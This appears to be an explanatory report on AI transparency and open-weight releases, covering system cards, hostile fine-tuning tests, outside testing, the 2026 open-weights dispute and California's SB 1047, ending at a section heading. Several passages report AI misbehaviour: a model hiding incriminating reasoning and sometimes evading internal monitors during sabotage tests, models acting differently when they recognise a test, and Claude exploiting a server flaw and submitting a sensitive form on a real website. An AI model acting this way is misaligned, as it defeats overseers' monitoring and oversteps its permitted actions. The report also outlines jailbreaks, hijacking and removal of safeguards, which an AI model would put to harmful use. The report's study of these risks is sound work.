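IBM chose to put in the effort to release a model's weights, describe in detail how it built the model, and publish risk tests and a misuse policy. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba could have said more about safety while still releasing their models' weights.

IBM had a component average of 100 but did not give openness advocates everything they want. It names its training datasets and links to the public ones, but it does not distribute the training data, citing licensing restrictions. It earned the point for outside access to the data because an auditing firm could see it. The scorers also did not require IBM's training code to match what it used internally, or require IBM to describe datasets it had made itself. The Open Source AI Definition is stricter on both of these requirements.

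IBM also had less to lose from openness than the leading developers. It put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at about $10 million, and Writer, the only other company with full marks for compute, reported $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. Google, for example, said that exact figures could reveal trade secrets and help bad actors work out its methods.

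The two demands are hardest to reconcile when tests show that a model could help someone cause severe harm. IBM holds back any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, its own public set of test prompts. The model in its report scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on each of the seven risks, so the report does not show what a company would do if its model failed. Those scores apply only while the model's safeguards are in place.

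One indicator shows why the index cannot detect this conflict. Companies earn a point for disclosing how they protect their weights from theft. Anthropic and Google earned it by describing their security measures, while IBM earned it by explaining that it restricts access during training and then lets anyone download the model.

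## What four kinds of model release make public

An index score counts the questions a company has answered. The files and documents a developer releases with a particular model show what outsiders can find out about it. Four releases, two of them from OpenAI, cover the main possibilities.

The closed model is GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same sections on training data, internal use and dangerous abilities as the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's predecessor in about 40,000 words. The entries for Astra below draw on both models.

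The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in mid-July 2026. OpenAI released gpt-oss, also an open-weight model, in August 2025 after testing what an attacker could turn it into. The fully open examples, both from Ai2's Olmo family, are Olmo 3, a flagship from November 2025, and Olmicro, a set of five small models released on 30 November 2026.

An entry of "unconfirmed" leaves open whether the developer published the item. It is not a finding of secrecy.

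| | Astra (closed) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | gpt-oss (open-weight) | Olmo 3 and Olmicro (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Released | Released | Released, with checkpoints |
| Licence | None; customers accept terms of service | Moonshot's own Kimi K3 License | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | Apache 2.0 (Olmo 3) |
| Training data | One general sentence | Undisclosed at the announcement | General description | Released |
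| Training code | Withheld | Parts of the infrastructure code | Withheld | Released |
| Compute | No figure in the section on training | Efficiency relative to the previous model | 2.1 million chip-hours | Chips and training time (Olmicro) |
| Danger tests | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Unconfirmed | The same three areas | Not part of the main test suite (Olmicro) |
| Results after hostile fine-tuning | Unconfirmed, but SecureBio tested a version without biological safeguards | Unconfirmed | Below OpenAI's "High" danger level | Unconfirmed |
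| Outside testers | SecureBio, Gray Swan | Unconfirmed | METR reviewed the methods | Unconfirmed |
| Safety framework | Preparedness Framework | Unconfirmed | Preparedness Framework | Unconfirmed |
| Incident channel | Company reports; reports to the state under SB 53 | Hugging Face discussion page | Hugging Face discussion page | Hugging Face discussion page |

### One sentence on data in a 40,000-word card

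In its section on GPT-6 Astra's training data, OpenAI says only that the datasets were diverse and that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. In the same section, it explains in general terms how the model learned to reason, but gives no figure for computing power.

Anthropic also did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training section of the card for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

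OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss. In the model card, it reported that training the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Because gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, competitors could learn less from the figure. This fits Wan and colleagues' observation that developers are most secretive about their most expensive models. gpt-oss has a permissive licence, but it does not meet the Open Source AI Definition because OpenAI released neither the training code nor a detailed account of the data.

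The Astra card is much more informative about what nobody could learn from the weights. OpenAI's safety framework has two danger levels, High and the more serious Critical, and GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reports that, in response, it encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and paused internal projects that did not comply.

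Some of the disclosures are unflattering. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. It found that GPT-6 Astra controls this text better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

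OpenAI also revised the card during its first month. It corrected results on a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong settings, removed a chart to reduce confusion, and added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. A change log lists these revisions, but anyone who relied on the card at launch was using some incorrect numbers.

### How an outside tester changed a closed model

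Gray Swan, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model. One ran without its biological classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Another, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards.

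In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The first version without classifiers refused 2.1% of these requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would not have affected ordinary users. It would have mattered to someone who got past the classifiers or had permission to use the model without them. SecureBio chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio published its findings two weeks after the release.

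Safety-minded readers still find gaps in system cards. In one exercise for the Fable 5.2 card, expert teams used the model to work on biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next danger threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it. Without that information, readers cannot tell how close the result was to the threshold.

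Another complaint concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit of the same model, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the card gives almost no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test. Researchers with the weights could try to measure the effect themselves, but people who have only the card depend on Anthropic to do it.

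### What outsiders can do with Kimi K3 and Olmo

Moonshot released Kimi K3's full weights and a technical report. It also released parts of its infrastructure code, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Such code helps people run a large model efficiently, but they would need more to repeat its training. Moonshot described the training as about 2.5 times as efficient as its previous model's, but outsiders cannot work out from that ratio alone how much computing power the company used.

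Few people have the equipment to use the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card for Dell's customers lists one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia B300 chips. A university department may not be able to run the model, let alone fine-tune it, but a company, a government or anyone else who can rent enough hardware could.

Kimi K3's missing safety entries matter because the model is strong. The Decoder reports that it scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, and its release set off a policy dispute over open weights. General benchmarks do not show whether a model can help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Safety advocates most want to see tests for such dangers when a downloadable model performs near the level of the leading closed ones.

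Ai2 gives outsiders far more to work with. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an announcement by a member of the development team, lists the full training data, code, checkpoints and training logs among the released items. The main dataset, Dolma 3, contains 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from the web, scientific literature and code, according to Business Wire. Ai2 also built OlmoTrace, a tool for tracing a model's output back to its training data. This addresses one of the main complaints about open weights, that outsiders who find a flaw can't find its source.

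Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints across five model sizes with *Introducing Olmicro*. Researchers can use them to find out when a model acquired an ability, or to restart training from an earlier point and change one thing. The smallest model takes about a day to train on a single machine with eight chips. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. That is about a hundredth of the chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b, although Ai2 used newer and faster chips. A modest laboratory could therefore repeat at least the smaller training runs to check Ai2's account of how the models were made.

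Ai2 compared Olmicro with 37 other models on multiple-choice questions, reading, mathematics and coding. None of these tests measures dangerous abilities. This omission matters less than it would for a stronger model, because the largest Olmicro has about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3, and someone looking for help with a pathogen could already download much more capable models. The Olmicro models also have few safeguards to test, because they are base models that Ai2 has not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

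Users of all three open releases can normally report problems on each model's public Hugging Face page. Other users can see the reports, which is an advantage over a private complaint to a company. But the developer does not have to respond, and people who misuse a downloaded model have no reason to post there.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss as an attacker would

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, argues that earlier safety tests had a key flaw because they tested models as developers released them, whereas a determined attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model before using it.

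This matters less for a closed model because the company controls access to it. OpenAI screens requests to Astra, can make the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk, and monitors the model whenever it uses tools. A downloaded model comes without these protections. OpenAI acknowledged that others running gpt-oss would make their own decisions about safety.

OpenAI first tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, which stayed below the High danger level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It then used what it calls malicious fine-tuning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to High, and whether releasing it would add significantly to the biological ability already available from open models.

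OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The model also performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below High. gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI did not consider the advance substantial. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

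METR (2025) reviewed the experiments and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and METR describes that scope as intentionally narrow. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. The review is useful evidence about how OpenAI ran the tests, but METR did not independently decide whether the model was safe to release.

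OpenAI has better training tools and more expertise than almost any attacker, so its own attempt was a reasonable estimate of the worst case in August 2025. It is less reliable as a forecast, because people who downloaded gpt-oss can still fine-tune it with methods and data that appear years later. The comparison with existing open models could miss a large increase that builds up over many releases, each adding only a little to the last.

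Because the weights are public, other researchers can challenge OpenAI's conclusion by fine-tuning gpt-oss and seeing whether it reaches a higher level. In this case the two kinds of transparency support each other, because outsiders can use the weights to check a claim published in the safety report.

OpenAI could not justify releasing its strongest models in the same way. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). An attacker with Astra's weights would start above the level that gpt-oss failed to reach even after hostile fine-tuning.

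SecureBio's tests of Astra with its safeguards removed are the closest counterpart to the gpt-oss experiment. The version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on evading DNA screening. On difficult virology questions, the first version without classifiers scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. These results show roughly what the model could do for people if OpenAI published the weights or someone stole them. They do not show how much more capable hostile fine-tuning could make it.

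*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a middle course, in which Anthropic offers the same underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for the less restricted Mythos. This gives some researchers access to abilities that Anthropic considers too risky to offer everyone. It does not satisfy openness advocates, because Anthropic still decides who gets access.

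### What developers withhold on safety grounds

Publishing some information, such as hazardous training data, could cause harm. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially on dangerous biology, from the training data for gpt-oss by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. A list of everything the filters caught would direct someone trying to make a pathogen to useful material.

Openness advocates are the main critics of secrecy about training data, because outsiders cannot check whether the filters worked. The usual substitute for releasing the data is a description of how it was filtered, and the Open Source AI Definition also requires the filtering code. A developer could also let a trusted outsider inspect the data, as IBM did with an auditing firm.

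The safety argument for withholding data, however, applies to only a small part of most datasets. Text about dangerous biology does not justify withholding trillions of words about other subjects, for which developers usually cite copyright or competition. Ai2 publishes its datasets, so outsiders can search them for hazardous text. People who want to misuse that text could search for it too, but much of it came from the public web and scientific papers.

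Developers also withhold test questions, because once a model has trained on them, a high score may show only that it remembers the answers or has learned to refuse those particular prompts. OpenAI tried to avoid this when it measured how well GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It used one AI attacker to write half of the test prompts and kept that attacker's output out of the training data. If such prompts were published, developers could easily train later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

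Openness advocates object to secret tests because nobody else can rerun them. Ai2 publishes its evaluation tools for this reason. When a test is secret, the best substitute for rerunning it is an independent tester with its own questions. SecureBio, one such tester, publishes its scores, methods and limitations, and checks its work against a shared standard for outside assessments. Readers still have to trust SecureBio, but they don't have to rely on the company selling the model.

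Safety advocates generally have less reason to object when a developer keeps its test questions secret than when it leaves out information about the test conditions. OpenAI supplied some of that information in its first revision of the GPT-6 Astra card, which clarified which alignment evaluations it had built after training. A developer can disclose that without revealing any questions.

Details of weaknesses are a harder case, because they overlap with the incident reports that safety advocates want. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude did things it should not have done during tests and internal work. For example, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local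 government agencies.

Anthropic did not name the organisations and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This secrecy hurts safety advocates most. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders cannot check that without knowing what happened and where.

Anthropic instead disclosed the flaws privately. It notified every affected agency and briefed the White House, so the people who could fix the flaws knew about them. The public could learn more if Anthropic published the details after the agencies had repaired their systems. SecureBio did something similar with Astra, describing the missing refusals only after OpenAI had corrected them.

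Waiting to disclose a flaw until it is fixed works less well for open-weight models, because a corrected version does not replace the copies people already have. Publishing the flaw warns honest users but also alerts attackers that the old copies are still vulnerable. If the flaw is kept secret, those users remain unaware of it, and attackers can still search the weights for it.

A report that has to omit material can at least state who controlled the omissions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of a series the company publishes every three to six months, includes a section on the scope of its redactions. METR opened its review of gpt-oss by stating that OpenAI had to approve the text. Readers therefore know that OpenAI could have removed material, but they cannot tell from that note whether it did.

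## The July 2026 open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The model cost much less than the American models it nearly matched. US officials were already discussing action against Chinese developers, including sanctions on any that had copied American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes Kimi K3 as the trigger for an industry campaign against restrictions on open weights.

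The campaign's main document was an open letter dated 24 July. NVIDIA's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's later copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

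### The signatories' argument

Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own systems. Two paragraphs deal with safety, and the core of the argument there has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Closed models can be breached, misused or fail without outsiders noticing.
2. Open weights let many people examine a model's behaviour, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.
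3. Open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.
4. Openness may therefore be one of the most important paths to AI safety.

The signatories concede the main objection, that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks.

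The signatories use "transparency" to mean that outsiders can examine the model itself. They ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, but they don't ask developers to publish their own training data, safety tests or incidents. Alder, the hypothetical company that posts its weights but publishes nothing about its tests, could sign the letter without changing its practices.

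### Amodei's reply

In the post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States has, and he considered it irrelevant to that risk whether the weights are public. His second worry was cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He argued that open weights may raise these risks because developers can hardly apply guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the model. But he thought that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

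Amodei disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories had not written "necessarily", so he was partly replying to a stronger claim than theirs.

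Amodei instead proposes mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests should show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. To be effective, the scheme would have to be global and include China. Amodei thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

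The post leaves open whether anyone would publish the results and what would happen to a model that did badly. If developers could not release the weights of such a model, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on the most capable open-weight models. *Open Questions On Open Weights* finds Anthropic's position ambiguous for this reason, since the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

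The US government instead settled in August on a voluntary review of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specified that the exemption was for models made by US companies. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public could not read the rules the government was using to test closed models.

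By late November the administration had imposed no restrictions on Chinese open-weight models either. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Customers would learn where a model came from, but the rule would not require anyone to release the model's components or disclose safety information.

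### What outsiders can learn from the weights

The letter's second premise depends on what people can do with weights that they cannot do with a hosted service. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) helps answer this by distinguishing between access to the model, information about the model, and the time testers have.

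Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets them fine-tune the model and see its activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. Most outside evaluations of AI models use only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

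Anyone who can download and run the weights has white-box access. Researchers can search the activations for signs that a model recognises a test, or use them to find attacks that questioning alone would miss. They can also fine-tune the model to see what an attacker could turn it into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such hostile fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

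Tests on downloaded weights are also easier to repeat because the copy stays the same, whereas a company can update or retire a hosted model before a second laboratory can rerun an experiment on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed versions and reproducible attack methods among the advantages of evaluating open-weight models, but recommends reporting access, documentation and transparency separately from how well a model resists attack.

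The table compares what three kinds of tester can normally do.

| | Anyone with the weights | Customer of a hosted model | Tester chosen by a closed-model company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Yes, with no company filters | Yes, with the company's filters | Yes, sometimes without filters |
| Study its activations | Yes | No | Only if the company allows it |
| Fine-tune it | Yes | Only if the company offers it | Only if the company allows it |
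| Repeat a test on the same version | Yes | Until the company changes or retires it | While access lasts |
| Test before release | No | No | Yes |
| See the training data | Only if published | Only if published | Only if the company shares it |
| See internal tests, incidents and decisions | Only if published | Only if published | Only if the company shares them |

In the last two rows, which concern information, someone with the weights is no better off than a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training data, code, evaluation tools and documentation as sources of additional benefit, but developers have to share these separately from the weights.

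A tester chosen by the company behind a closed model can sometimes learn more than someone with the weights, because the company can share internal results and give the tester access before release. The company can also provide some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards could probably keep the security risks manageable. But testers often get little time. The independent evaluator Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company also chooses the testers, which the signatories want to avoid.

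### An official test of downloaded weights

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models, has used open weights in much the way the letter describes. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own cloud servers and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July.

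CAISI first repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, in science and mathematics, and got the same results, which helped confirm that its copy of GLM-5.2 was working properly. It then ran its own selection of tests on the model and on closed American models. For the tests of ability, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer filters switched off. The scores below are percentages.

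| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Translating programs into another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test, which Z.ai could not have trained on. CAISI still judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

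The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked, although CAISI's automated search for new attacks succeeded sooner than it did against the closed American models.

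Z.ai had published no results on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI could produce such results without asking the company for anything, which is strong evidence for the letter's second premise. But, as with Alder, the evaluation couldn't show whether Z.ai had run similar tests before releasing the model.

The weights would have let CAISI remove GLM-5.2's trained refusals or do hostile fine-tuning. It did neither, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The report also covers the model only as CAISI hosted it, and it might behave differently on Z.ai's own service.

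Readers also have some reason to want CAISI's results checked. One of its tasks is to compare American AI with adversaries' AI, and when it evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025, its announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Other laboratories can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the public tests, but not CAISI's private ones, which include those for hijacking and safeguards.

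CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3 without its weights, which Moonshot had not yet released. They published their findings on 23 July, the day before the letter. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a selection of cyber tests. As a result, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its estimate of overall cyber ability on a single benchmark and gives it a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

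Even so, the testers found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated corporate network attack in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, and the most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

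Timing is the main weakness of relying on public weights for safety. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared three weeks after the release, too late for any finding to keep the weights private. Outsiders tested Kimi K3 earlier but less thoroughly, and Moonshot released it. Amodei's proposal addresses the timing, but testing before release protects the public only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result.

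### Finding faults and fixing them

The comparison with open-source software works well for faults that harm the person running a program. If researchers find a flaw in a web server, its owner can install the fix and is then safe from attackers who know about the flaw. Likewise, a business that runs GLM-5.2 has good reason to install a version that better resists hijacking, and public testing helps it choose one.

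Misuse is different because the attacker runs the model. Someone who wants help with an exploit will not install an update that makes the model refuse. The UK's AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models were little obstacle in its own cyber tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

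The signatories are therefore right that open weights help people find faults, but Amodei is right to doubt that open weights make safeguards easier to provide. Outsiders may design better safeguards for an open-weight model, but they cannot stop a hostile user from removing them. Amodei mentions modular training methods that might eventually change this, though he presents them only as promising research.

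Z.ai itself now accepts much of this. In November 2026 it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework lists independent scrutiny and a broader pool of evaluators among the benefits of open weights. It also recommends a lower warning level for dangerous abilities than for closed models, because developers cannot control an open-weight model after release. An open-weight developer and a safety organisation could therefore agree on what the weights reveal and on the need for careful testing before release.

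Krikorian, whose company Mozilla signed the letter, objects that the ability to withdraw a model matters less than Amodei suggests, because a developer can cut off only its own customers and the people Amodei fears were never customers. But an attacker who wants to use a closed model has to become a customer or steal it. The objection is stronger once a comparable open-weight model exists, because someone whose account has been closed can download that model instead.

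The longer open models lag behind closed ones, the longer a closed company's controls matter. The UK institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. During this lag, defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare for attackers who will later have similar abilities without the safeguards.

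The July break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the claim about defenders. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when the company tried to analyse the attack logs, closed models refused because of security concerns, and it used open models it could run itself. This is one case in one field, and it does not address Amodei's point about biology. Testing before release would only partly settle the disagreement, because tests can measure what a model can do but not whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

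### Legal protection for people who test closed models

A closed-model company could give outsiders some of the freedom that comes with open weights by promising not to punish them for testing. Companies' terms of service usually forbid actions that safety testing requires, such as trying to get dangerous answers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that researchers had to wait for approval from unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts, which they wouldn't need to test a downloaded model.

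A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Computer security already has a version of this. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Such protections often leave out AI safety work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* observed that some companies protected people who looked for security flaws but not those who studied harmful or unreliable behaviour. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

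US copyright law also creates uncertainty because it restricts breaking the digital locks on protected works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that common ways of testing AI probably don't violate that rule by themselves. But the Copyright Office granted no exemption, and researchers who use other techniques may still face claims under copyright law or the anti-hacking law.

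In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, introduced a standard promise for AI companies to adopt. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), the promise gives clear authorisation and legal protection to people who test AI systems in good faith. It covers only the systems of companies that adopt it.

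Legal protection also doesn't stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts or limiting how many questions they can send, so AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* calls for a technical safe harbour as well. With both kinds of protection, an outsider could test Birch, the hypothetical company that publishes its safety results and keeps its weights private, without depending on its goodwill. The outsider still could not study the model's activations, fine-tune it freely or keep a copy for later. But the protections would improve scrutiny of the system that most customers use, including its filters, which someone testing downloaded weights doesn't see.

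### Why some safety advocates stay neutral

Most safety groups took no side in the dispute, though it can look like a contest between openness and safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats whether to release weights as a decision to make model by model. Releasing some models' weights could enable severe misuse, keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power, and some models would be dangerous either way.

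*Open Questions On Open Weights* gives further reasons for neutrality. Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, so closed companies have no solution for open-weight users to undermine. If they find one, their lead of about six months would give them time to warn others and prepare before a dangerous open-weight model caught up. The essay also grants that open weights are one of the few ways for people to own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms.

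The essay argues that early disasters from misuse will be small and that governments will react strongly to them. An AI model will make a biological attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so a limited attack should come first and prompt a ban. The essay acknowledges a serious counterargument that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack first. The narrowing gap in cyber ability is another reason for caution, since it shortens the time to prepare.

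Waiting for an early warning also works only if someone recognises it. The developer of a closed model may have account records that connect an attack to a user, but an open-weight developer has no such records. Investigators might find the model on a suspect's computer, or they might never learn that the attacker used one. Safety advocates who are willing to wait therefore still need incident reports, and for open-weight models much of the information in them would have to come from victims, hosting companies and the police.

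## California's SB 1047: disclosure tied to control over released models

California's Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener and co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, would have required large AI developers to publish their safety rules and report incidents to the state. It would also have held them responsible for some of what other people did with their models, and openness advocates mainly opposed that part. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

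The bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing power to train. No publicly released model was that large at the time. Training the biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the strongest open-weight model of that summer, took less than half the FLOP threshold, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

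### Two kinds of duty in one bill

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contains five main disclosure duties. A developer had to:

- publish its "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish the auditor's report, with the same limits on redaction;
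- send the state attorney general a yearly statement on the severe harms its model could cause and the risk that the protocol would not prevent them;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours;
- let employees warn the state about dangers without retaliation, and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

These were all safety disclosure requirements. None made a developer release weights, data or code, and a company with an open-weight model could have met them about as easily as one with a closed model.

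Other duties presupposed some control over the model, or over what people made from it. A developer had to:

- be able to shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled;
- test for the risks of later changes to the model, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards;
- take reasonable care to prevent the model and its "derivatives" from causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
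- keep the model private if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would do so;
- pay damages for violations, plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute (30% for repeat violations) if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

Under SB 1047, a model's derivatives included unmodified copies, some modified copies, and copies combined with other software. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

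A developer could not accept the first list of duties and decline the second. It had to explain in its published protocol how it would meet all its duties, and the auditor had to check that it had met them.

### When a stranger removes the safeguards

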